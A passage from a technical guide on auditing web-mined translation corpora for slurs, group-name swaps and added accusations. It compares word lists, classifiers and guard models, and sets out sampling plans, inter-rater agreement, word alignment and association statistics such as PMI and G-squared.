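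Even in French, the lists may have missed more sentences than they flagged. They flagged only 898 of about 473,000 translations. The overall miss rate was probably lower than the 2.9% in the readers' sample, which came from the sentences most likely to go wrong, but even a tenth of that rate would mean about 1,370 missed sentences.

### Trained classifiers

Word lists miss paraphrases and deliberate misspellings, as *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out. A classifier learns from labelled sentences, so it can catch insults that contain no listed word.

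In *MuTox*, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on speech in 30 languages that native speakers had labelled. On automatic transcripts, the *No Language Left Behind* lists had an average precision of 17% and a recall of 35%. The lists detected 89% of the toxic utterances in Finnish but none in Mandarin or Urdu. A classifier doubled the average F1 score from 0.19 to 0.38. These figures are rough, partly because the team had used the same lists to choose some of the recordings. The results for individual English entries are more useful to an auditor. "Stupid" and "fool" caused many false alarms, but matches on slurs were usually correct, so auditors should count slurs separately from mild insults.

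The classifier with the widest coverage is now OmniTOX, from *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which accepts 1,600 languages but has been tested on only 30. The paper measures it by *AUC*, the probability that a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The mean over the 30 languages was 0.86, against 0.80 for MuTox, but individual languages ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

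OmniTOX also relies on sentence embeddings, and its developers warn that the encoder was not trained to preserve differences in toxicity. If the same encoder confuses a neutral name with a slur during mining, OmniTOX could miss the resulting bad pair. A word list does not have this problem, so there is good reason to run both.

Another option is to translate the text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that this beat classifiers trained on other kinds of data in 13 of 16 languages. It is risky here because the translator may itself swap slurs and neutral terms. Prompting a language model to classify the text did worse in six of seven low-resource languages, though the model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards.

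Newer and larger models do better, but unevenly. Sabadin and colleagues tested two *guard models*, language models that screen requests to chatbots, alongside a word list and a classifier. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged, then the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

| Language | Word list | Classifier | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 52 / 42 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
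| Polish | 14 / 85 | 41 / 46 | 31 / 19 | 64 / 3 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 44 / 52 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 58 / 19 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The hateful sentences contained no slurs, so the misses bear on defamation rather than on slur detection. The false alarms are more worrying. Many of the harmless sentences simply mention a group or object to hatred of it, and nearly every sentence in this kind of audit mentions a group. (All three researchers have ties to a company that develops moderation systems, but the tests use public data and open models.)

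Classifiers also misjudge dialects and in-group speech. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the widely used toxic-bert model scores African American English 1.8 times higher than standard American English for toxicity on average, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". Of the harmless examples of queer slang in *SLAyiNG*, one classifier flagged 8% and another flagged 31%.

A word list at least shows which entry caused each hit, so a native speaker can correct it. A classifier gives only a score, and if a company hosts it, the auditor may lose access to it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls Perspective API the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody will be able to rerun an audit that relied on it. The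 safest combination seems to be a word list that speakers have checked and a downloadable classifier to look for what the list misses.

### Calibrating the detector

Raw classifier scores are not comparable between languages, because harmless text scores higher in some than in others. *Omnilingual MT* corrects for this by subtracting each language's average score on harmless text:

$$\Delta=(z_{\text{out}}-\mu_{\text{out}})-(z_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{in}})$$

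Here $z$ is the raw score of one side of the pair and $\mu$ is the average for harmless text in that side's language. A large $\Delta$ means that the output looks more toxic than the input. The team set a threshold for each translation direction that 5% of harmless pairs exceeded, and also required the output's own toxicity probability to be above 0.20. Separate thresholds make sense, since *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (HB, Ptaszynski and colleagues, 2026) found that the best threshold for recognising reclaimed slurs varied significantly between English, Spanish and Italian. For this audit, the harmless pairs should name the groups under study, because otherwise the threshold will be too low for a classifier that reacts to the names themselves.

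Native speakers then need to label a few hundred pairs from the actual corpus. Suppose the detector flags 10,000 of the million pairs that name a group. Speakers read 200 of the flagged pairs and find 60 harmful, a precision of 30%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions, runs from 24% to 37%, so roughly 2,400 to 3,700 of the flagged pairs are harmful.

Reading 200 unflagged pairs is much less informative. Even if none is harmful, the interval reaches 1.9%, which allows for almost 19,000 missed pairs. Planting errors is a better way to estimate recall. Speakers take 200 harmless pairs, replace the neutral term in each output with a slur, varying the inflection and spelling, and run the detector on the result. If it catches 140, its recall on planted slurs is 70%, and the estimate of 3,000 harmful pairs rises to about 4,300. This still leaves out any slur the speakers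 did not think of, so the people who wrote the list should not also plant the errors.

Comparing a detector's error rates across languages takes many labelled cases. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a detector has the same 10% error rate in ten languages and each has 100 labelled cases, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about nine percentage points through chance alone. With 200 cases per language, an auditor has an 80% chance of detecting one language where the true error rate is 20%. For the same chance of detecting a true rate of 15%, the auditor needs about 800 cases per language.

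## Reading samples by hand

A detector finds only the kinds of harm that somebody listed or labelled for it, but a person reading the pairs can also notice others, such as a slur nobody thought of or a group's name swapped for its rival's. The basic procedure is to draw pairs at random, have two people label each one with the same fixed codes, measure how well they agree, and report each language separately. Reading 100 pairs per language this way quickly exposes a worthless corpus, but it will almost never expose a harmful correspondence unless the auditor changes how the pairs are drawn.

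### The audit of 205 corpora

Most later audits copy the method of Kreutzer and colleagues, who audited 205 language-specific corpora from five public datasets. They took 100 random lines from each corpus, or every line if there were fewer. Together, their volunteers were proficient in about 70 languages, and they relied on dictionaries and web searches for other languages. Each line had one labeller, who used six codes for translation pairs.

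| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CC | Correct translation, natural sentence |
| CS | Correct, but only a word or short phrase |
| CB | Correct, but boilerplate, such as a reference number |
| X | Both languages are right, but the translation is wrong |
| WL | At least one side is in the wrong language |
| NL | At least one side is not language at all |

The volunteers flagged offensive and pornographic text separately. Three of the five datasets contain translation pairs. In the table below, "correct" combines the first three codes, and "wrong translation" is code X.

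| Corpus | Languages read | Correct | Wrong translation | Correct, weighted by size | Wrong translation, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 29% | 54% | 32% |
| ParaCrawl 7.1 | 21 | 76% | 19% | 83% | 15% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 68% | 51% | 47% |

The first two percentages count every language equally, while the weighted ones give large languages more influence. Developers had mostly tested these corpora on large languages, which probably explains why few people had noticed the problem. In CCAligned, a further 31% of lines, averaged across languages, were not language. ParaCrawl did best, and people had also checked it more than the others. *Human evaluation of web-crawled parallel corpora for machine translation* (Ramírez-Sánchez, Bañón and colleagues, 2022) describes quality assessment, including human evaluation, as an ongoing part of that project.

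Across all five datasets, 87 of the 205 corpora had fewer than 50% correct lines, and 15 had no correct lines. A single figure per language is sometimes too coarse because quality can differ by script. CCAligned's Urdu was 100% correct in its usual script but 0.5% correct in Latin letters.

WikiMatrix's errors are the most relevant here. Many of its wrong pairs had the same form but different facts, such as an English sentence naming the British prime minister paired with a Dutch one naming the prime minister of the Netherlands. The crop-list problem is the same kind of error.

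Kreutzer and colleagues report that more than 10% of the lines were pornographic in 11 CCAligned languages, although their per-language table shows only nine. The worst was Oromo, at 24%. Latvian, with almost five million pairs, had 14%. (Anyone recruiting readers should warn them.)

Yet the volunteers flagged almost nothing as offensive in about 12,200 pairs from the three corpora. The average was 0.01% in CCAligned, and there were no cases in the ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix samples. This is limited reassurance, because the audit aimed for an upper bound on quality and so encouraged volunteers to forgive mistakes if most of the meaning came across. A good translation with one slur could pass as correct, and only a reader who knew the word would flag it.

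### How far to trust the readers

To test whether readers need to know the language, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers relabel ten of the CCAligned samples. When judging only whether a pair was correct, the non-speakers matched the proficient speaker 79% of the time on average. With all six codes, the published mean is 66%, but the ten figures behind it average 54%. The team considers the 79% result strong evidence that people can label well without knowing the language.

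That seems right for gross faults, but raw accuracy overstates how well non-speakers judge pairs. In Javanese, the non-speaker agreed with the speaker on 92% of the pairs, but only 5% of the pairs were correct, so rejecting every pair unread would have scored about 95%. In Turkish, where 45% of the pairs were correct, the non-speaker's accuracy was 64%.

Harmful pairs are rare, so the same problem will affect any comparison between two readers. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for it:

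$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. Suppose two readers each mark five of 100 pairs as harmful and have three of those in common. They agree on 96 pairs, but $\kappa$ is only 0.58 because they would agree on 90.5% by chance. If they had none in common, they would still agree on 90 pairs, and $\kappa$ would be slightly below zero.

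Non-speakers can still save the speakers a lot of time. Kreutzer and colleagues note that anyone can spot the wrong script or different numbers on the two sides, and that searching the web for a sentence usually leads to the page it came from. They also observe that "errors tend to repeat", so a word mistranslated once will often be mistranslated many more times in the same corpus. This is probably the paper's most useful remark for this kind of audit. But non-speakers cannot recognise slurs in the language, so native speakers have to judge identity terms.

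A single native speaker is not enough either, because even members of the same group disagree so much about slurs. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which concerns questions translated into 24 languages, sets out a stricter design in which two bilingual readers label every item, a third settles their disagreements, and the auditor reports agreement for each criterion. The readers also grade each error by its consequences, from cosmetic to serious enough to invalidate the answer.

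Kreutzer's codes have no such grading, and a botched map caption and a slur both get an X. An auditor could keep the six codes and add a second label for every pair whose input contains an identity term:

| Second label | What the output contains |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An acceptable word for the same group |
| Slur | An offensive word for the same group, with no counterpart in the input |
| Swap | The name of a different group |
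| Accusation | A crime or failing that the input does not mention |
| Dropped | No mention of the group |
| Matched | An offensive word that does have a counterpart in the input |

The readers should also copy out the offending word for each error. Three errors with three different words are probably scattered noise, but three errors with the same slur are almost certainly a harmful correspondence.

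It also helps to check other pairs from the same source. For *English to Central Kurdish Speech Translation* (2026), the team listened to 1,000 pairs of speech and text and found seven misaligned (0.7%). They then went back to the original talks and found that most of the other segments were correctly aligned, which suggested occasional slips rather than a systematic error. At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no misaligned pairs about half the time.

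### What later audits found

*Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) applies Kreutzer's codes to Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker of one eastern variety read 100 examples from each corpus. The English–Lombard data from *No Language Left Behind* reportedly contains 8.7 million pairs, but only one of the 100 sampled was usable. The 95% Wilson interval is 0.2% to 5.4%, so even at the upper bound, fewer than half a million pairs are usable. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to reject a corpus this poor.

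The same reader found 25% of WikiMatrix's English–Lombard pairs usable, compared with 12% in Kreutzer's audit, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The more recent audit lists 10,435 pairs and the older one 43,790, so the two teams probably read versions with different margin thresholds. Audits should therefore state exactly which version of the corpus they used. A subset of WikiMatrix that Signoroni had earlier cleaned and validated by hand still had 11 bad pairs in 100, so reading every pair once does not remove every error.

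A random sample can also mislead because it treats the corpus as uniform. In *Quality Does Matter*, Ranathunga and colleagues (2024) ranked the pairs in several mined English–Sinhala, English–Tamil and Sinhala–Tamil corpora by a similarity score. They took the top, bottom and a random 25,000 pairs from each corpus, and people labelled 250 pairs from each portion. The quality of the portions differed significantly. The team also trained a separate translation system on each portion, to compare quality with the number of pairs held fixed. For some corpora, the system trained on the top portion could match one trained on human-curated data.

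Developers often keep only the best-ranked pairs, so an auditor should sample from the data they will train on. A pair whose only fault is a slur probably ranks high, since every other word matches. The portion that looks cleanest to an ordinary reader may hold most of the harmful pairs that remain after filtering.

It is unclear how well human ratings of text predict the quality of a model trained on it. In *Do Language Models Care about Text Quality?*, van Noord and colleagues (2024) had people rate samples of several single-language web corpora, then trained language models on each corpus. The raters preferred MaCoCu and OSCAR, but the model trained on CC100 scored highest. They concluded that quality did not seem to play a significant role in their experiments.

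For translation, Kreutzer and colleagues did find a link between data quality and model performance. Across 21 languages, the share of correct pairs had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the scores of a translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. The correlation was 0.66 for the total number of pairs and 0.73 for the estimated number of correct pairs, calculated by multiplying the share by the total. These results need not conflict, because translation pairs can be wrong in ways that single-language text cannot. Average scores are still a poor guide to harm, since the memorised errors in Raunak and colleagues' experiments did not lower them.

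### What 100 random lines miss

If a share $p$ of the pairs is bad, the chance that a random sample of $n$ pairs contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At $p=3\%$, a sample of 100 still has a 5% chance of containing no bad pair. Finding nothing in 100 lines therefore allows a rate of nearly 3%, or three million pairs in a corpus of 100 million. The general shortcut is $3/n$. (The two-sided Wilson interval is a little more cautious and gives 3.7%.)

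Suppose a corpus of 100 million pairs has 12,500 inputs that contain a certain identity term, and 1,000 of those (8%) have a slur in the output. That is one bad pair in 100,000 across the corpus. A random sample of 100 pairs would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. An auditor would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Kreutzer's volunteers took from under two minutes to two hours per 100 lines, depending on the text and how well they knew the language, so this would take about 100 to 6,000 hours.

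If the auditor instead draws 100 pairs from the 12,500 that contain the term, the amount of reading stays the same, but about eight of the pairs will be bad. The chance of seeing at least one bad pair is 99.98%, and the chance of seeing at least three is 99%.

The required sample size depends on the lowest rate that the auditor wants to catch.

| Share of the term's pairs that are bad | Pairs to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Pairs to read for a 95% chance of seeing three |
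|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

These figures assume that the readers recognise every bad pair. If they recognise only 80%, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and they need to read 74 pairs rather than 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The right target is a judgement call. A slur in 2% of a term's pairs will rarely become the model's top output if the good translations mostly use one wording. But the rate can be much higher in certain contexts, as in the 50-pair example. Suppose 5% of the term's pairs are complaints, and 60% of those contain the slur while no other pairs do. The overall rate is then 3%. A random sample of 30 of the term's pairs would miss the slur about 40% of the time, whereas a sample of 30 complaints would almost certainly include it.

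### A sampling plan by term

The following plan uses about 100 pairs per term, which two speakers can manage for a few dozen terms in each language.

1. *Collect the pairs.* Find every pair whose input contains any form of the term, in every script, and count them. Do this separately for each direction in which the developer will train. If there are fewer than about 300, read them all.
2. *Spread the sample over sources.* Record the website of each pair where it is known, and limit how many come from any one site. If 100 pairs come from ten sites, and each site always uses the same word for the group, they carry only as much information as ten independent pairs. Finding no slur would then still allow a rate of about 26%.
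3. *Split by context.* Draw 60 pairs from ordinary sentences and 40 from sentences with negative words nearby, such as the "late" and "lazy" that triggered WeChat's slur. Finding nothing in these samples rules out rates above about 5% and 7% respectively, with 95% confidence.
4. *Plant some errors.* Mix in about ten pairs with planted slurs, as in the detector test, to get a rough idea of how many the readers miss. Leave these pairs out of the final count.
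5. *Label independently.* Two native speakers apply both sets of labels without seeing each other's answers or any detector's score. A third settles disagreements, but the auditor keeps the original labels, because a split over whether a word is offensive is itself worth reporting.
6. *Follow up every hit.* After one slur, swap or accusation, read another 200 pairs with the same term. If the same offending word comes up three times, treat the correspondence as confirmed and look for that word in the rest of the corpus.
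7. *Report each term separately.* For each language, script and direction, give the number of pairs available, the number read, the harmful ones, the interval and $\kappa$.

For 40 terms, the first round contains 4,000 pairs per language and direction, plus the planted ones. Assuming 20 seconds a pair, each of the two main readers would need about 22 hours. An auditor with less time could first read 30 pairs for every term and save the full sample for the terms for those most often insulted. If 10% of a term's pairs are harmful, reading 30 has a 96% chance of turning up at least one.

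Because steps 2 and 3 deliberately oversample some pairs, the raw count no longer estimates the overall rate. The auditor has to weight each group's rate by its true share of the term's pairs:

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here $\hat p_h$ is the share of bad pairs found in group $h$, and $W_h$ is that group's share of all the pairs with the term. In the complaint example, the readers might find 24 slurs in 40 complaints and none in 60 other sentences. The raw rate would be 24%, but complaints are only 5% of the pairs, so the estimate is $0.05\times0.60=3\%$. The auditor should report both the 3% and the 60%, since the 60% better predicts what the model will do with a complaint.

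When many pairs come from the same site, an ordinary confidence interval will be too narrow. *XHotpotQA* uses a *cluster bootstrap* to handle a similar problem, where several judgements are about the same source item. For websites, the auditor would repeatedly resample whole sites at random, with all their pairs, recalculate the rate each time, and take the range that contains 95% of the results.

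Software may soon do much of the first reading. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) has an AI agent audit a Slovak web corpus. For the invented term above, a language model could read all 12,500 pairs instead of 100, and might catch a slur that appears on only one site. But guard models tend to flag harmless sentences that mention a group, and a model trained on similar web text may accept the slur as the normal translation. Native speakers would still have to read random samples of both the pairs the model flagged and the pairs it passed.

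The plan covers only the terms on the list, so the auditor should also read 100 ordinary random lines per language. These will show whether the corpus is in the right language, and will occasionally include a group or an insult missing from the list.

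## Searching the whole corpus for lopsided word pairings

Reading 100 pairs per identity term can confirm a harmful correspondence, but only for terms someone has listed. A computer can search every pair for output words that appear unusually often when the input names a group. If a slur regularly replaces the group's ordinary name, the slur should stand out even if nobody listed it.

1. *Normalise.* Unify character encodings and spellings, and restore words disguised with asterisks. Group the forms of each input term so that its counts are not split. Leave the output words ungrouped, because in some languages an insulting name differs from the neutral one only in its ending.
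2. *Count.* For each pair, record once which terms the input contains and which words the output contains.
3. *Align.* Estimate which output word corresponds to the term.
4. *Score.* Measure how far each combination of term and output word exceeds its expected count.
5. *Set aside matched slurs.* Remove pairs whose input is itself offensive and score again.
6. *Rank.* Sort the combinations and compare each identity term with control terms.
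7. *Read.* Show native speakers the top 50 or so output words for each term, with example pairs for any word that is not obviously harmless.

Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, for purposes such as building bilingual dictionaries and measuring gender stereotypes. None of that work combines the steps to look for slurs in a parallel corpus, so it doesn't show how many harmful correspondences the full procedure would find or miss.

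The search should run in both directions. The first pass scores every output word against a list of identity terms, which can reveal unlisted slurs, accusations and swapped names. The second scores every input word against a list of slurs, including any found in the first pass, and can reveal groups that nobody thought to include. Together, the two passes miss a correspondence only if both of its words are missing from the lists.

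### Working out which words correspond

Words can occur together without translating each other. Sentences about the Sámi often mention reindeer, so the Norwegian word for reindeer will appear opposite "Sámi" far more often than chance predicts. *Word alignment* estimates which word on one side of a pair corresponds to which word on the other, so it can distinguish a slur that replaces the group's name from one that occurs elsewhere in the sentence.

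The classic method is IBM Model 1, from 1993. It assumes that each output word comes from one input word, or from an invisible "null" word if it has no counterpart. For an input with words $x_1,\dots,x_l$ and an output with words $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the probability of the output is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\varepsilon}{(l+1)^m}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=0}^{l}t(y_j\mid x_i)$$

Here $t(y_j\mid x_i)$ is the probability that input word $x_i$ translates as $y_j$, $x_0$ is the null word, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant. The model ignores word order.

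The software can work out the likely alignments from the translation probabilities, and can estimate those probabilities by counting translations in the aligned text. Neither is available at the start, so it begins with a guess and alternates between the two steps, a method called *expectation-maximisation*.

Suppose a corpus has only two English–Norwegian pairs, "Sámi music" with *samisk musikk* and "music" with *musikk*, and the null word is left out. Each English word starts out equally likely to produce either Norwegian word, so in the first pair the software credits half of *musikk* to "music" and half to "Sámi", and splits *samisk* the same way. In the second pair, all of *musikk* goes to "music". In total, "music" receives 1.5 credits for *musikk* and 0.5 for *samisk*, so its probability of producing *musikk* rises to 1.5 / 2 = 75%. The next round splits the credit again using the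 new probabilities.

| Round | "music" → *musikk* | "Sámi" → *samisk* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 88.6% | 71.5% |

Further rounds move both figures towards 100%. "Sámi" gets its translation by elimination, because "music" increasingly accounts for *musikk*. If the first output contained a slur instead of *samisk*, the same arithmetic would make the slur the translation of "Sámi". An auditor can therefore use the finished table of probabilities to see how the corpus translates each identity term.

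Moore (2004), in *Improving IBM Word-Alignment Model 1*, explains why training can align rare terms with the wrong words. Suppose an identity term occurs only once, next to a common word whose translation in that sentence is one it receives only 10% of the time. Aligning both words correctly gives a probability of 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1. Splitting the rare term's probability evenly between its own translation and its neighbour's gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so training favours the wrong alignment. If the neighbour's translation is an insult, the auditor gets a false alarm. Moore reduced alignment errors by about 30% by adding a small imaginary count to every possible translation, giving the null word more weight and choosing better starting values.

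#### Aligners based on embeddings

Newer aligners use an encoder that gives each word piece an embedding that depends on the rest of the sentence. They compare every piece on one side with every piece on the other and convert the similarities into probabilities, both from input to output and in reverse. They link two pieces if both probabilities exceed a small threshold. Two words are aligned if any of their pieces are linked.

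The usual measure of accuracy is the *alignment error rate*. Human annotators mark some links as sure ($S$) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as at least possible ($P$). If the software produces the links $A$, its error rate is

$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

*OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares older and newer tools on English paired with several languages. The table gives error rates in per cent. FastAlign and GIZA++ rely on IBM-style word counts, and the others use pretrained encoders.

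| Aligner | Chinese | German | French | Romanian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastAlign | 38.1 | 27.0 | 10.5 | 27.0 | 51.1 |
| GIZA++ | 35.1 | 20.6 | 5.9 | 26.4 | 48.0 |
| SimAlign | 21.6 | 16.6 | 7.5 | 22.3 | 46.6 |
| AwesomeAlign | 13.3 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 18.7 | 37.4 |
| AccAlign | 11.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.8 |
| OmniAlign | 8.5 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 29.6 |
| BinaryAlign | 4.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 14.3 |

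BinaryAlign has the lowest error rates, but it needs a separate model for each language pair, trained on alignments made by people. It also performs badly on long texts. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese–English test pairs, BinaryAlign's error rate rose to 22.8%, while OmniAlign's barely changed. This weakness matters more for translated documents than for mined sentences. OmniAlign's error rate on six languages it had not been trained to align ranged from 4.5% for Dutch to 19.1% for Hungarian.

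These averages count words like "the" and "of" as much as names and insults. *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025) builds an aligner from the encoder of the *No Language Left Behind* translation model and also measures errors without such function words. Excluding them lowered the aligner's error rate for Chinese from 18.8% to 10.6%. It had the lowest rate of three aligners in six of eight languages, but its rate was still 23.4% for Hindi and 36.5% for Japanese, so an auditor should not rely on any single link.

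Mined data will probably be harder to align than the standard test sets. *OTTAWA* (2024), which describes an aligner designed to detect hallucinations and omissions, notes that those sets consist of clean translations, in which few words lack a counterpart.

It seems sensible to run both a count-based and an embedding-based aligner. The count-based aligner learns from the corpus under audit, so it does not need a pretrained encoder that covers the language. The embedding-based aligner is more accurate and can handle words that appear only once or twice in the corpus. But either may miss an added accusation. If "terrorist" appears beside a correct translation of "Palestinian", it corresponds to nothing in the input, and a good aligner will leave it unlinked. The auditor therefore also needs the plain co-occurrence counts.

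### Measuring the association

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 pairs. An identity term occurs in 500 inputs, a slur occurs in 2,000 outputs, and 40 pairs contain both.

| | Slur in output | No slur in output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in input | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| No term in input | 1,960 | 997,540 | 999,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the two words occurred independently, the expected number of pairs containing both would be 500 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 1. Three statistics describe the gap between this expected count and the observed count of 40.

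*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed and expected frequencies:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}=\log_2\frac{40}{1}\approx5.3\text{ bits}$$

Each bit means a doubling, so a PMI of 0 is chance and 5.3 bits is 40 times chance.

The *conditional probability* is the share of the term's pairs that contain the slur:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{40}{500}=8\%$$

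The *log-likelihood ratio*, $G^2$, compares the observed count $O$ in each of the four inner cells with its expected count $E$:

$$G^2=2\sum O\ln\frac{O}{E}\approx2\,(147.6-37.4-38.6+39.0)\approx221$$

A large $G^2$ means that chance is a poor explanation for the table. Unlike PMI, it accounts for the amount of data. If every count doubled, PMI and the conditional probability would stay the same, but $G^2$ would double to 442.

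The conditional probability is the best indicator of risk, because a well-fitted model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its data. PMI can rank a pairing highly even if the slur appears in only a tiny share of the term's pairs.

There is some evidence that PMI in training text predicts model behaviour. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used sentences that differ only in whether they express a stereotype, such as "lazy" or "diligent" Italians. For two language models with about a billion parameters each, it measured how much more strongly the training text associated the stereotyped wording with the group. Stronger associations correlated with stronger model preferences for that wording, even after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training but significant from step 2,000 onwards in both models. The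 study was correlational and used single-language text, so it supports using PMI to choose what to read, but not to predict how often a translation model will produce a slur.

### When the slur is on both sides

Suppose that in 10 of the 40 pairs the input also contains the slur's counterpart, so the output is a faithful translation. Removing only those 10 pairs leaves 30 slurs in 490 pairs.

But the slur's other 1,960 pairs will also include faithful translations. If 1,500 of the 2,000 outputs containing the slur match a slur in the input, including those 10, removing all 1,500 pairs has a surprising effect.

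| | All pairs | 10 matched pairs removed | All 1,500 matched pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the corpus | 1,000,000 | 999,990 | 998,500 |
| Term in input | 500 | 490 | 490 |
| Slur in output | 2,000 | 1,990 | 500 |
| Both | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected by chance | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| PMI | 5.3 bits | 4.9 bits | 6.9 bits |
| Conditional probability | 8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| $G^2$ | 221 | 150 | 233 |

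The last column has fewer suspicious pairs than the first but stronger evidence. After the faithful translations are removed, the slur is rare in the rest of the corpus, so finding it 30 times with one term is more surprising. The auditor should therefore remove matched slurs from the whole corpus, not just from the term's own pairs.

Removing every pair with an offensive input would also remove real errors. WeChat's slur appeared when the sentence was a complaint, and complaints often contain insults. If the input swears at somebody but names a group neutrally, a slur for the group in the output is still an error. It is safer to ignore a slur in the output only when the aligner links it to a slur in the input. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar check on a translator's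 output but leaves it to future research. Classifiers are a bad choice for this step because their false alarms on group names would discard the pairs under study.

Alignment also helps explain the 30 remaining pairs. If the software links the slur to the identity term in 24 of them, the slur is probably replacing the group's name. If it links them in only two, the slur probably belongs to another part of the sentence.

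### Rare words and many comparisons

Suppose another identity term and another slur each occur only once in the million pairs, in the same pair. Their PMI is $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000)\approx19.9$ bits, far higher than 5.3, so a list ranked by PMI would be crowded with chance pairings like this one. Ranking by $G^2$ corrects the order, since the single pair scores about 30 and the repeated slur scores 221.

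Alignment counts have the same weakness, because a word pair that occurs once and is linked once has a link rate of 100%. Moore (2005), in *Association-Based Bilingual Word Alignment*, subtracted 0.9 from the number of links before dividing by the number of co-occurrences. One link out of one then scores 10%, while 100 out of 100 scores 99.1%. This discount raised his precision from 96.7% to 98.7% when he recovered 60% of the correct links.

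Checking 40 identity terms against 50,000 output words takes two million tests. At the usual 5% significance level, chance alone could produce 100,000 false alarms.

In *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, Moore estimated how many rare words would match by chance in 500,000 English–French pairs from the Canadian parliament. Two words that each occur once have a 1 in 500,000 chance of landing in the same pair, so a match looks highly significant. But the corpus had 17,379 such English words and 22,512 such French ones, which make about 391 million possible combinations, so about 782 matches should occur by chance. Moore found 19,312, so only about 4% of them were likely to be accidental. Most of these matches were real, but each was far less certain than the individual test implied.

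The same calculation works for any cut-off. The auditor estimates how many word pairs would reach the cut-off by chance and divides that by the number that actually do. In Moore's corpus, this ratio, the expected share of noise, was 26% for pairs with a $G^2$ of at least 10, 2% at 20 and just under 1% at 22. (Moore's own scores are half as large because he leaves out the factor of 2.) A noisier mined corpus needs its own estimate. Moore also showed that Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximations that make $G^2$ unreliable for rare words, took only 16% longer to run, so there is little reason not to use it.

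A more general remedy is the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*. The auditor sorts all $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The auditor keeps the first $k$ results. With $q=5\%$, at most about 5% of the kept results should be false alarms on average, provided that the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways. With two million tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.000000025 to be kept on its own, and the slur with a $G^2$ of 221 easily meets that threshold.

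Strict cut-offs are most likely to miss harmful correspondences for small groups. If a term occurs in only 50 of the million pairs, three pairs with the slur give a $G^2$ of about 15, and four give about 22. A cut-off of 22 would therefore miss a slur that appears in 6% of the term's pairs and only just catch one that appears in 8%. The sampling plan addresses this by having people read every pair for terms this rare.

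A pairing that passes the cut-off is unlikely to be due to chance, but most real associations are harmless, like "Sámi" and reindeer. It makes sense to use $G^2$ or Fisher's test to discard pairings that could be due to chance, then rank the rest by conditional probability. Readers can skip the good translations at the top of the list.

### Comparing with control terms

Sometimes a slur is a common match for every kind of input, for instance because a spam site has paired obscene lines with harmless ones. The auditor can compare the identity term with *control terms* to tell this general contamination from a fault that targets one group.

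Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, provide a simple way to measure how lopsided a pairing is. They subtract a word's PMI with one group of words from its PMI with another, which leaves the logarithm of a ratio of two conditional probabilities. In English Wikipedia, they found that "nurse" was about 3.7 times as likely to occur near words for women as near words for men. Their method counts words that occur near each other in the same text, but an auditor can apply it to training pairs by counting words that occur on opposite sides of a pair.

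Say the slur occurs in 30 of the identity term's 490 pairs, and in 5 of the 5,000 pairs that contain a set of control terms. The ratio is

$$\frac{30/490}{5/5000}\approx61$$

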